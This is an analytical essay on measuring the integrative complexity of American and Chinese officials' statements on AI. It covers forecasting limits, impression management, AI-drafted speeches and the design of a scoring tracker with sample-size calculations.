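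Low scores did not always precede war. The lowest score belongs to the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, which led to a much larger war in Vietnam. But the United States also scored low in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by the Nationalists, as did the Soviet Union when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and neither country went to war. In the Berlin crisis that began in 1958, American scores were among the lowest in the set and Soviet scores among the highest, and that crisis also ended peacefully.

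Random errors in AutoIC's scores may hide part of any real effect, since such errors usually make a relationship look weaker. Other errors could create a false effect. For example, AutoIC must have scored Soviet leaders in translation, which could have distorted their scores. Leaders may also publish more short announcements and fewer long speeches as a crisis approaches, which could lower their average score without any change in how they think.

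### Chinese leaders

Morrison's texts include none by Chinese leaders, and no published study appears to have tested whether Chinese leaders' scores change before a crisis turns violent. The closest study is the 2019 profile of Chinese officials and executives by Suedfeld and colleagues, which reports average scores but doesn't relate them to any crisis's outcome.

Those averages could still serve as a rough baseline. Xi Jinping and Li Keqiang scored 2.24 when speaking about the economy, close to the 2.10 and 2.21 they scored in an earlier study of their statements on many topics. A group of Chinese civilian leaders in that study averaged 2.02. Hand scores and AutoIC scores aren't interchangeable, but all these figures are low enough to leave limited room for a drop. If scores for the Soviet speeches at the United Nations failed to fall because they were already near the bottom, scores for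 Chinese leaders' speeches might not fall either.

The heads of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also regulates AI, scored much higher, at 3.04. Suedfeld and colleagues describe this as somewhat above the usual range for their counterparts abroad. The score may partly reflect a diplomatic style of speech. Their example of a passage that scores 5 is a statement that differences between the Chinese and American internet industries "should not be obstacles" because the two can complement each other. This connects two things but doesn't mention anything that Americans might fear.

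In 2019, Suedfeld and colleagues also forecast that if the Hong Kong protests and the economic slowdown came to threaten the Communist Party's leadership, references to power would rise, complexity would drop and a crackdown would follow. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, which fits the predicted crackdown. To test the other two predictions, someone would have to score the leadership's statements from the months in between.

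One older study covers China, but only through foreign newspapers. Suedfeld examined editorials from 1947 to 1982 in the *New York Times*, *Pravda* and the Toronto *Globe and Mail* about relations among the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and China. Complexity fell when relations between two of these countries went badly.

### Symptoms and forecasts

Editorial writers don't order attacks, so the fall in their scores suggests that declining complexity can be a symptom of worsening relations without being a cause of war. The 2003 review by Suedfeld and colleagues mentions similar drops during acute social stress among novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association. A shared cause, such as fear of war, could simplify what everyone writes and also make war more likely.

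A symptom can still be a useful warning, but it gives no reason to think that coaching leaders to speak in a more complex way would make war less likely. Complexity scores can also fall for harmless reasons. Politicians speak more simply during election campaigns, so an American president's score might fall in the autumn of an election year whatever is happening with China.

To show that scores can forecast events, researchers would have to make predictions before they know the outcome. Stewart came close with a study of political violence in Zimbabwe in 2007 and 2008, using newspaper columns by Nathaniel Manheru, a close aide of President Robert Mugabe. Complexity, references to power and belief in one's ability to control events together accounted for a large share of the variation in government violence. But Stewart fitted the model to the same period it was explaining, and a model with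 several variables can always fit some pattern in two years of data. A real test would be to fit the model to the first part of the period, then check how well the unchanged model predicted the rest. Stewart couldn't do this with the data available, and says it is still uncertain whether such a model could forecast events as they happen.

Suppose that somebody did run that test and the results were good. Assume that 5 percent of crises end in war, and that a drop in scores comes before 70 percent of the wars and 20 percent of the peaceful outcomes. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good signal. In 1,000 crises, they give:

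| | Drop in scores | No drop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Peaceful outcome | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Of the 225 crises with a drop in complexity, 35 end in war, so a drop raises the chance of war from 5 percent to about 16 percent. An analyst who predicted war after every drop would be wrong 190 times out of 225. When there is no drop, the chance of war falls to about 2 percent (15 out of 775).

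The same signal looks far better in a sample like the one from 1977, in which two of the five crises ended in war. Starting from 40 percent, a drop raises the chance of war to .28 / (.28 + .12), or 70 percent. This figure is higher only because the sample contains a much larger share of wars than an analyst would meet in practice.

If only 5 percent of crises end in war, a drop in complexity would make war as likely as peace only when such drops occur before fewer than 4 percent of peaceful outcomes. The Berlin crises alone make that hard to believe. War is even less likely outside a crisis. If the chance of war in an ordinary month were 0.1 percent, a drop would raise it to about 0.35 percent.

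A 16 percent chance of war would justify calling the other government or reviewing the intelligence again, but moving forces toward the rival would be dangerous because of the security dilemma.

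## What a high or low score does not show

An official's scores may fall because the official has stopped considering the rival's view, or because the audience or speechwriter has changed. Even a score that does reflect how an official thinks doesn't show whether the official is right about the rival or about what to do.

### Speaking to an audience

Most researchers who score political texts assume that people who talk about an issue in simple terms also think about it in simple terms. The rival explanation is impression management, or choosing words for their effect on listeners. Suedfeld and colleagues credit Tetlock with arguing that leaders may simplify to look firm, or add complexity to look more open to the other side than they are.

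A government that sees no alternative to a confrontation and a government that wants to look that way may both be close to a confrontation, so the difference may not matter for forecasting. It matters a great deal for measuring perspective-taking, because the second government may understand its rival very well.

Impression management can't easily explain every drop in scores. A government planning a surprise attack has good reason to sound thoughtful and open, yet attackers' scores usually fell. Saddam Hussein's scores also fell as a United Nations deadline approached after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Desperate leaders may hope to win concessions by sounding immovable, which might explain Saddam's scores but hardly those of an attacker who needs the victim to suspect nothing. Stress from noise in one case and an approaching exam in another also lowered the scores of university students who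 had little reason to impress anyone.

Comparing public with private statements is a more direct test. Stress should simplify both, while impression management should simplify only the public ones. Suedfeld and colleagues list five studies that made this comparison. The studies of Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 and of the Kennedy administration in the Cuban missile crisis found the gap expected from impression management. The other three, on revolutionary leaders, on Winston Churchill and his opponents, and on Mikhail Gorbachev, did not.

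Both explanations can be true of one leader. *Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises* (1994) compares what Neville Chamberlain told the British cabinet in 1938 and 1939 with the messages Britain sent to Germany. Low complexity in the messages was associated with a competitive strategy, as it would be if the government was trying to look firm. Low complexity in his cabinet statements was associated with high stress. A German analyst who had only the messages could have learned something about British tactics but much less about the strain on Chamberlain.

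The private record of Saddam Hussein bears most directly on how a leader sees an adversary. Dyson and Raleigh (2014), in *Public and private beliefs of political leaders*, compared 330,000 words of Saddam's speeches and interviews with 58,000 words from transcripts of private conversations. A computer searched both for signs of hostility, belief in control, and complexity. Saddam's outlook was much the same in public and in private most of the time. But he described the United States in more hostile terms in public and with greater conceptual complexity in private, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. So an American analyst with only the speeches would have judged his general outlook fairly well but underestimated how much nuance he saw in the United States. (The usual caution about conceptual complexity applies, since it tracks hand-scored integrative complexity poorly.)

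Even private statements have an audience. Ministers want to impress their colleagues, and people who expect to be famous may write their diaries for future readers. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that if people also try to impress themselves, no evidence could count against the claim that they are managing impressions.

In a study of US senators' speeches, conservatives scored lower than moderates and liberals, but they might have differed only in how they liked to sound. To reduce this problem, Tetlock later interviewed British members of Parliament under a promise of confidentiality, and some criticized their own parties. Moderate socialists still scored higher than moderate conservatives, who scored higher than the extremes on both sides. Serving AI negotiators are unlikely to agree to such interviews, but retired ones might.

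Audiences also affect scores in ways that are hard to guess. Students in one experiment wrote more complex essays for readers they knew agreed with them than for readers they knew disagreed. Israeli prime ministers used more complex arguments when asking parliament to accept a conciliatory policy toward Arab states than when asking it to accept a hostile one. The speaker's job matters too. Canadian members of Parliament in the governing party gave more complex speeches than members of the opposition. An American senator who attacks the administration's AI policy and then joins the administration might therefore score higher within months without having learned anything about China.

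Analysts of US-China relations have no private transcripts, so the nearest substitute is to compare what one official says to different audiences in the same few weeks. If the official's scores fall with domestic audiences but hold steady with foreign ones, impression management is the likelier explanation. If they fall with every audience, a real change in thinking becomes more plausible, though the official may still be managing impressions with all of them.

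### Speechwriters, committees and AI models

Officials don't write everything they say, but Suedfeld and colleagues argue that leaders usually keep control of important statements by writing much of the text themselves, editing drafts by hand, giving writers firm instructions, or choosing writers who think as they do. *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?* (Savoy, 2025) reports that Lyndon Johnson, for example, told his speechwriters to use "four-letter words" and four sentences to the paragraph.

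This defense works better for some governments than others. Suedfeld and colleagues give Japanese prime ministers as an example of leaders who merely deliver what officials have written. Many Chinese statements on AI are probably similar, since they repeat approved phrases. An analyst can still learn about the ministry or the party from the scores of these statements, but shouldn't attribute the scores to the speaker.

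Translation is another possible source of error. When researchers scored official English translations alongside originals in Russian, German, Hungarian, French or Spanish, they never found a significant difference in complexity. Suedfeld and colleagues see no reason to expect one in other languages but acknowledge that it could appear in a non-European language, which makes Chinese the obvious one to test here.

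AI models may now also write some of these texts. To test how closely they could imitate American presidents, Savoy had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, write State of the Union addresses in the names of six presidents from Reagan to Biden. Each prompt included the president's name, the year, a list of topics and the real address. Savoy generated ten versions of each of 37 speeches with each model, because the drafts were only about a tenth as long as the originals.

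The imitations were easy to tell apart from the real speeches. Words like "we" and "our" made up 8.3 percent of GPT-4o's text, against 4.2 percent of the presidents'. GPT-4o also used more positive words (7.2 percent against 4.3) and fewer negative ones (1.0 against 2.1). When Savoy compared the full vocabularies, the real speeches formed one cluster and each model's drafts formed their own. Ghostwriters probably wrote the real speeches, so the experiment mostly compares human ghostwriters with artificial ones.

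Savoy measured style and did not score integrative complexity. GPT-4o matched the presidents on LIWC's score for analytic thinking (79.0 against 78.9), but that score is nearly useless as a substitute for expert complexity ratings. It is unclear whether AI drafting would raise or lower a complexity score. A cheerful draft with few negative words may leave out a policy's drawbacks and score lower, but if the model habitually adds "on the other hand", that may raise the score, especially on AutoIC. If American and Chinese offices used similar models, their scores could converge without either side understanding the other any better.

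Savoy thought that readers could still identify AI-written political texts of more than about 2,000 words. Most readouts are shorter than that, and newer models may be harder to detect. Analysts can instead look for a sudden change in several habits of style, such as sentence length and the use of "we", in the same week as a change in complexity. They can also compare how much scores have changed in prepared texts and in unscripted answers, rather than the scores themselves, because spoken and spontaneous language usually scores lower than written language.

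### A complex account that gets both sides wrong

Suppose that a Chinese official says:

> Washington restricts chips because it fears that our companies will sell cheaper phones to American families. We restrict rare earths because we want our mines to last. Both concerns are reasonable, but each makes the other worse. The more one side restricts, the more the other stockpiles, and the resulting shortages make both sides' worries seem justified.

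A coder would probably give the official's statement a 5, because it accepts two concerns and explains how they interact. But the official misstates both sides' reasons. The American government's stated reason for its controls is China's military modernization, and China introduced its rare-earth controls in response to American tariffs.

Tetlock writes that integrative complexity has no necessary relation to whether a position is correct. Suedfeld and colleagues cite a study with a computer-based decision support system that found no link between complex decisions and good ones. A weak link may still exist in some settings. Karvetski and colleagues found one between patterns of reasoning and accurate forecasts, but their rating for dialectical reasoning contributed nothing to it. Trying harder does not guarantee accuracy either. Landau-Wells's participants tried to imagine the fears of people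 they disagreed with and did no better than chance.

An analyst can measure accuracy separately. A second coder, who hasn't seen the complexity scores, lists every belief or fear that a text attributes to the rival and checks each against what the rival's officials have said over the past year. Two American officials might both average 3.0 for complexity, while 16 of the first official's 20 claims about China match what Chinese officials have said, compared with only 6 of the second's 20. The first official knows Beijing's public statements better, but the comparison can't show whether Beijing means them.

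### Slavery, Germany and India

Many scholars regard complex reasoning as better reasoning, or even as morally better. Three political arguments from history show why that is a mistake.

A 1994 study by Tetlock, Armor and Peterson, which Suedfeld and colleagues summarize, covered the American argument over slavery before the Civil War. Moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to preserve the Union scored higher than either radical abolitionists or supporters of slavery. Tetlock's explanation is that people who care strongly about two conflicting values have to look for a trade-off between them, while people who put one value first do not.

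The moderates, who scored high on complexity, correctly predicted that the abolitionists' demands could lead to a terrible war or the breakup of the country. But they were willing to let slavery continue to avoid this. Most people today admire the abolitionists, who scored low and were willing to accept either outcome to end slavery.

Value conflict also makes scores on AI harder to interpret. An American official who cares about both chip sales and military security will probably score higher on export controls than one who cares only about security, even if the two understand China equally well.

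The other arguments both involve Churchill, who in the 1930s opposed the appeasement of Nazi Germany and self-government for India. *Churchill's Cognitive and Rhetorical Style* (Tetlock and Tyler, 1996) found that his views on both issues were less integratively complex than his opponents', in private as well as in public. Opinion today overwhelmingly favors Churchill on Germany and his opponents on India.

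Chamberlain's policy on Germany was more complex than Churchill's, and it also made more effort to see the other side. Chamberlain tried to balance deterrence with assurances that Britain understood Germany's legitimate security concerns, while Churchill thought that the Nazi government understood only force. Chamberlain's policy would have made sense if Hitler had mainly wanted security. On India, Churchill relied on a crude picture of the other side. According to the Wilson Center's *Churchill and India*, he drew on Katherine Mayo's *Mother India*, a one-sided attack on Hindu society.

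The British public could not tell from Churchill's low complexity which of his warnings to believe. The Wilson Center article argues that his campaign against Indian self-rule was one reason his warnings about Germany went unheeded.

Tetlock and Tyler argue that good judgment means switching between simple and complex thinking at the right times, not that simple thinking is better. This is sensible but hard to apply, because people often learn which kind a situation called for only afterward. Tetlock and Tyler also don't conclude that Churchill was a simple thinker. He scored higher than his opponents on a separate measure, which the paper calls cognitive complexity. They note that any verdict on Churchill depends on moral values and on guesses about what would have happened under a different policy.

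Some statements about AI ought to get the lowest score, 1. An official who restates Biden and Xi's agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as an absolute rule will score 1. An official who instead weighs the speed of an AI system against the risk of error will score higher, but few people in either country would be reassured. Before calling a low-scoring statement rigid, an analyst could ask whether that label would still seem fair if the other government had made the statement.

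### When seeing both sides is costly

Complex thinking takes time and can draw attention away from what matters most. Suedfeld and colleagues argue that a clear, immediate answer may work best against a stubborn or hostile adversary, and that complex thinking can delay or blur it. Their main example is Munich, where Chamberlain, the more complex thinker, lost to Hitler.

The experimental evidence linking complexity to delay is indirect. People who expected to justify their views to an expert gave more complex answers, but accountability also made people more likely to procrastinate, pass decisions to others and pay attention to irrelevant information. The experiments changed how accountable people felt, which may have caused both the complexity and the delay, so the results don't show that one led to the other.

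Some evidence suggests that complexity helps. Early in the Civil War, the Union generals facing Robert E. Lee scored far lower than he did and could not decisively beat him, even with larger armies. Ulysses S. Grant, who did beat him, scored higher than Lee. But by then Lee was short of men and supplies, which could explain both his lower scores and his defeat. Lee was also fighting for the slave states, so his high scores are another reason not to treat complexity as a virtue. Of Morrison's two hypotheses, the evidence favored the one in which complex leaders are better at avoiding violence. Exploitation is therefore a risk with certain opponents, but there is little sign that it usually happens.

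To check whether complex thinking is doing harm, an analyst could log when each problem arose, when officials made a decision, what they offered and what they got in return. If an official's scores stay high while deadlines pass and concessions go unanswered, the complexity may be doing harm. Delay could be dangerous in the planned channel for AI incidents, where an official who receives an alert should consider more than one reading of it but may have only a few hours to reply.

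### Two drops of the same size

Suppose an American under secretary gives most of the administration's speeches on China and AI, and the average complexity of those speeches falls from 2.7 in March to 1.8 in May. Here are two ways this could happen.

In the first case, the under secretary and a few colleagues decide in April to end the AI dialogue with Beijing. They stop discussing what China might offer. The under secretary, who called Chinese fears of a chip cut-off reasonable in March, calls them an excuse by May.

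In the second case, the under secretary's views don't change. Long speeches average 3.0 in both months, and short remarks at factory visits average 1.5. In March, 80 percent of the scored passages come from speeches and 20 percent from factory visits, so the average is 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7. In May, after a busy month of factory visits, the proportions are reversed, and the average falls to 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8.

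An analyst who saw only the two averages couldn't tell these cases apart. The following evidence would help:

| Further evidence | Decision to end the dialogue | More factory visits |
|---|---|---|
| Scores within each type of text | Lower in both types | Unchanged |
| Unscripted answers about China | Less complex | Unchanged |
| Treatment of Chinese fears | Dismissed where once accepted | Accepted in speeches, missing from short remarks |
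| Scores on unrelated subjects | Little change | Lower if factory remarks cover those subjects too |
| Preparations for the next round of talks | Canceled meetings, no staff assigned | Meetings as planned |
| Accounts from people who met the under secretary | No more talk of alternatives | The same alternatives as before |

A new speechwriter or a switch to AI drafting could also produce the same drop. Scores would fall within the speeches, as in the first case, but unscripted answers would stay as complex as before and preparations for the talks would continue. Other features of the writing style would probably change in the same week.

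## Building a tracker for American and Chinese statements on AI

Nobody appears to have published a running measure of how American and Chinese officials treat each other's position on AI. Scoring methods exist, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from other countries and disputes, so a tracker would be an experiment. Most of its design is meant to keep readers from mistaking a change in the available texts for a change in how officials see the rival.

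### Whose words to collect

The tracker needs to follow people who speak about AI and the other country often enough that their new statements can be compared with a baseline of earlier ones. On the American side, that probably means the president, the secretaries of the Treasury, state and commerce, and their spokespeople. Their nearest Chinese counterparts are Xi, Vice Premier He Lifeng, the foreign and commerce ministers, and the spokespeople of those two ministries. When someone new takes office, they have no baseline yet, so the tracker should show a gap instead of joining two people's scores into one line.

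Even the two governments have trouble choosing delegates with comparable roles. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the 2024 Geneva talks a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. A researcher who compared the two delegations' remarks would mostly have learned how technical experts differ from diplomats.

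Experts outside government belong in a separate series. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* offers a good model for choosing their texts. It covers every article from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, 140 in all. Anyone can repeat the search, which protects the researcher from the charge of picking the most hawkish articles. But a title search misses articles that discuss the subject under another name. Nearly all the articles this one found argued that China should move quickly on military AI, and few advised caution. The articles also don't represent the Chinese military's official position. Even this broad search never found more than 25 articles in a year, which may be too few for monthly scores.

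### Pairing American and Chinese texts

Speeches score differently from press briefings, so a comparison between governments should pair texts of the same type from the same occasion. Trump and Xi's toasts at a banquet in Beijing in May 2026 are about as well matched as two texts can be, but toasts are mostly courtesies. Trump's, in Senate Democrats' *President Trump and President Xi Exchanges Toasts at a State Banquet* (2026), began by thanking the host and recalling early American contacts with China.

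International meetings on AI are more promising. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists several from the middle of the year. The United Nations meeting in Geneva was open to all 193 member states, so both governments could address the same audience. The G7 summit in France would be a poor choice because China isn't a member, and the World AI Conference would be a poor choice because China hosts it.

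The two governments often announce the same thing in different ways. After the May summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had not yet formally announced it, and that Trump and Bessent had confirmed it only informally. The same thing happened in November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Pairing a television interview with a rehearsed Chinese statement would measure the difference between unscripted and scripted speech. If one side has no text of the same type within about two weeks, the researcher should leave the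 occasion out of the comparison between governments, but can still use each text in its speaker's own series.

Coders should read each text in its original language, even when the speaker has approved a translation. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo authorized the English version of an interview on US-China relations in Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), but the translator still chose the English words. The tracker should score official English versions as a separate series, since they show what Beijing wants foreigners to read. It would need coders who read Chinese even if a computer did the scoring, because the program would have to learn from hand-scored Chinese passages.

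### Comparing speakers with their own past

Suppose an American official's average falls from 2.7 to 2.4 and a Chinese official's falls from 2.2 to 1.9. The tracker can report that both fell by 0.3, but it shouldn't report that the American is the more complex thinker, because the 0.5 gap could come from language, training or the conventions of official prose.

It could also come from culture. Cross-cultural psychologists use "dialectical" to mean expecting change and tolerating contradiction, which differs from the dialectical complexity that coders look for. Abbe reviews experiments in which Chinese participants were more likely to predict that a trend would change, and Americans that it would continue. Hamm (2026), in *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*, reports on an analysis of 139 studies from 28 countries. It found that cultures vary in their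 comfort with contradiction and change, such as accepting that a person can be happy and sad at the same time.

If this habit carried over into official writing, Chinese texts might acknowledge two sides of an issue more readily, but they wouldn't necessarily score high. Someone comfortable with a contradiction may feel no need to resolve it, and a passage that accepts two views without relating them scores no higher than 3.

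There are also reasons to doubt that the habit is strong or general. Abbe reports that researchers who gave Americans and Chinese people 12 cognitive tasks under standardized conditions found very few differences, although earlier studies had found differences on some of the same tasks. In *The Complexity of Thinking Across Cultures*, Conway, Schaller and colleagues (2001) argue that the link between culture and complexity depends on the situation, and found that people from different cultures were dogmatic about different subjects. A Chinese official might therefore be more flexible than an American on trade and less so on Taiwan. Most of this research also tested ordinary volunteers, whose statements don't need a ministry's approval.

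People from the same group can respond differently depending on the language they use. In a test Abbe describes, people choose which two of a panda, a monkey and a banana belong together. Americans tend to pick the two animals, while Chinese participants tend to pair the monkey with the banana it eats. The difference was smaller when Chinese students took the test in English. The tracker may therefore need two baselines for an official who gives speeches in Chinese and writes op-eds in English.

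A baseline should cover at least a year, including both quiet and tense months, and compare briefings with earlier briefings and speeches with earlier speeches. It will still be little use for speakers already near the bottom of the scale.

### A second code for the rival's view

Alongside the complexity score, coders should give every paragraph that discusses the other country two scores from 0 to 2. The first is for whether the speaker states the other side's aim in terms that side would accept, and the second is for whether the speaker admits that their own side may look threatening.

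| Score | The other side's aim | How one's own acts look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not mentioned | No mention of the rival's alarm |
| 1 | Stated in terms the rival would reject | Alarm mentioned, but dismissed or left without comment |
| 2 | Stated in terms the rival would accept | Alarm accepted as understandable |

The question about one's own acts comes from the security dilemma. Abbe gives an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. During a 1967 truce in the Vietnam War, American policymakers took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as a sign of aggressive intentions. They didn't acknowledge that the United States could look aggressive too, since it was sending more troops and supplies at the same time. A text can describe the enemy in great detail and still leave out how its own side's acts might look to that enemy.

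Two essays from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, show how the code would work. One names Chinese policies that made Washington more cautious, including the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" and the Belt and Road Initiative. That earns at least a 1 for how China's own acts look, though the passage doesn't say whether the caution was reasonable. The essay also says that American policymakers feared a challenge to their country's global leadership. Some Americans would accept this as a fair description of their aim, but others would say they were worried about security, so a coder could defend either a 1 or a 2.

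In the other essay, Tsinghua CISS says that treating China only as a rival may produce political consensus in Washington but leaves less room for cooperation on shared risks. A complexity coder might give this a 3 or 4, since it weighs a benefit against a drawback. It would get no more than a 1 as an account of what the United States wants, because few American officials would agree that they restrict chips to build domestic consensus.

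Coders should copy out each claim about the rival's aims, remove anything that shows who made it, and ask three specialists from the country it describes whether that country's officials would recognize the aim as theirs, rather than decide this on their own. Officials in one government may disagree with each other, so the specialists should accept any aim that a senior official has stated in the past year.

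Specialists can also correct plausible beliefs about the other country. Many American commentators have described China as already ahead in AI, but *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* found that Chinese military writers mostly admired American progress and worried about catching up. The articles it studied stop in 2022, and a Chinese specialist would know whether those views have changed since.

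High scores on this code will probably be rare, which makes its reliability hard to judge. Suppose two coders read 100 paragraphs and each finds five in which the speaker admits the rival has reason for alarm, with three in common. They agree on 96 percent of the paragraphs, but they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance alone (.05 × .05 + .95 × .95), so kappa is only (.96 − .905) / (1 − .905), or .58. The researcher should give coders extra practice on paragraphs with high scores and report how often they agree on those.

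### The September 2026 summit texts

The two governments' accounts of Xi's visit to Washington look ideal for the tracker because they appeared within a day of each other and cover the same agreements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI, with the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments also announced a channel for incidents, which the Americans call SI incidents and the Chinese call AI incidents.

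A strict coder would leave both passages unscored because they only describe what the governments agreed, but a coder who had to give a number would give each a 1. The phrase "risks and benefits" is only the agenda for a meeting, though a beginner might score it higher because it seems to recognize two dimensions. Neither passage describes what either government hopes for or fears, so both get zeros on the second code.

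The difference in names is more interesting than the scores. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump objects to "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. But the Chinese list keeps the old name and includes no agreement to change it. Xi may have agreed to less than the White House described, or Chinese officials may have kept their usual term anyway. Complexity scores can't help decide between these explanations.

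Trump has said that all American government documents will use the new name, so a search for only "AI" or "artificial intelligence" would miss more and more American statements after September and make Washington appear to lose interest in the subject. The tracker also has to search for "super intelligence" and "SI". Someone then has to read the results, because many people use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans.

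Another problem is that news agencies publish the same text more than once. Xinhua put out a short bulletin on the AI agreement about four and a half hours before the full list. Counting both would give the agreement double weight.

The score may stay the same even after a change in wording that diplomats worked hard for. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the phrase had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese diplomats have long asked for respect, so the extra word may have mattered to them, but the sentence would get a 1 either way. Close reading works better on such texts. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared Washington's account of the May summit, which promoted deals, with Beijing's,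 which promoted a doctrine, and concluded that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability".

A low score also means something different for a list of agreements than for an argument. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that earlier in September, Trump called fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fearmongering to help the United States. These accusations would also score 1. A tracker that averaged them with the summit texts would show no change in a month when the two governments went from trading accusations to setting up a dialogue.

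### Scoring an argued text

Essays that argue a position give coders much more material to score. In May 2026, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, published *Beyond the AI Race*, which argues that describing AI as a race makes both countries less safe. Three of its passages show how much scores can vary within one text, though a trained coder might score any of them a level higher or lower.

Near the beginning, Xiao calls the idea of a race "intuitively appealing" and then "deeply misleading", saying that it doesn't account for how closely the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, rewards speed over safety, and increases mistrust. The passage would probably score 1, since all three criticisms support the same opinion and Xiao grants only that the opposing view is attractive.

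Later, Xiao proposes small steps, such as joint exercises on what to do when an AI system fails. Xiao writes that these steps may seem limited but could build enough trust to manage the risks even if political differences remain. Here Xiao acknowledges a weakness as well as a strength, and the passage would probably score 3.

The final part would probably score 4. Xiao accepts that the countries will keep competing but says they can still cooperate if they separate managing risks from competing over capabilities. This relates competition to cooperation, but it doesn't explain how governments could separate the two when the same chips and models matter to both.

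Xiao's essay is thoughtful and conciliatory, but it would do worse on the second code, with zeros on both questions. Xiao describes the security dilemma, saying that mistrust leads policymakers to see defensive measures as offensive. However, the essay names no Chinese measure that has alarmed Americans and never gives Washington's reasons for restricting chips.

The Brookings essay on urgent AI risks is a reasonable American counterpart to Xiao's essay. Experts outside government wrote both essays, in English, about how the two countries might cooperate. The Brookings essay discusses who should attend the talks, how to treat open-source models, whether China should have access to American models, and how the dialogue relates to chip controls. Coders would skip a list of these issues, as they would the summit texts, and score the passages that argue about them. But Xiao argues against a way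 of thinking, while the Brookings essay deals with how to organize negotiations, so the essays' average scores could differ for that reason alone.

Xiao's other work provides a useful baseline because the author, language and subject stay the same. In March 2026, Xiao wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that the two countries might struggle to become partners in AI but shared a responsibility to avoid causing a catastrophe together. In September 2026, Xiao called for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

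*Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (Xiao, 2026), from a forum in Shanghai in May, makes much the same case as Xiao's essay from that month, down to the examples of cyberattacks, biological risks and misuse by non-state groups. The two aren't independent, so ten paragraphs from each would contain far less information than twenty paragraphs by twenty different people.

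### How many paragraphs it takes

A tracker has to collect enough paragraphs to tell a real fall in complexity from the luck of the draw. Assume that scores have a standard deviation of 0.9. This would be the case, for example, if 25 percent of paragraphs scored 1, 43 percent scored 2, 25 percent scored 3, 6 percent scored 4 and 1 percent scored 5, for an average of 2.15. Assume also that the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 0.3 and accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when there is none. The number of hand-scored paragraphs needed in each period is then

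n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.9² / 0.3² ≈ 142.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The 2 is there because both periods' averages are uncertain.

The traditional minimum of five paragraphs per entry is far smaller than this. With five paragraphs in each period, a researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall only if it were at least about 1.6 points, enough to take an official from 3.0 to 1.4. Having the same chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 points takes 318 paragraphs per period.

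Machine scoring is cheaper per paragraph but requires more paragraphs. If machine scores correlate at .46 with human scores, as AutoIC's did for single paragraphs, a fall in the human scores appears only .46 as large in the machine scores, measured in standard deviations. The sample must therefore be 1/.46² times as large, or about 670 paragraphs per period. This assumes that the program's errors are random and don't change between periods, though a new speechwriter might change them.

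The figures so far also treat every paragraph as independent. Paragraphs from one speech resemble each other because they share a writer, an audience and an argument. If m is the number of paragraphs from each speech and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same speech, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for American and Chinese statements on AI. With ρ = .1, which may be optimistic, the requirements for each period are:

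| Sampling | Scored by hand | Scored by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Independent paragraphs | 142 | About 670 |
| Five paragraphs per speech | 199, from 40 speeches | About 940, from 188 speeches |
| Ten paragraphs per speech | 270, from 27 speeches | About 1,270, from 127 speeches |

Longer speeches can't make up for having too few of them. Even if each speech supplied an unlimited number of paragraphs, the researcher would still need about 15 speeches per period for hand scoring, or about 43 if ρ were .3.

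The calculation also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, that the spread of scores is the same in both periods, and that the researcher makes a single comparison, planned in advance. A speaker who nearly always scores 1 or 2 has a smaller standard deviation, so the researcher needs fewer paragraphs. Finding out whether one government's scores have fallen by 0.3 more than the other's takes twice as many paragraphs from each government, because the comparison involves four uncertain averages instead of two.

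One coder could score 270 paragraphs in about two hours. Finding 27 speeches that deal seriously with AI and the other country would be much harder, and few officials give that many in a year.

### How often to score and what to call a change

A monthly score for each official isn't feasible with these numbers. A more realistic plan is to collect texts continuously, report a figure for each government every six months, and give separate figures only for the few people who speak often enough. Each speaker and type of text should have a fixed weight in the government's average, so that a busy month of short remarks doesn't lower it.

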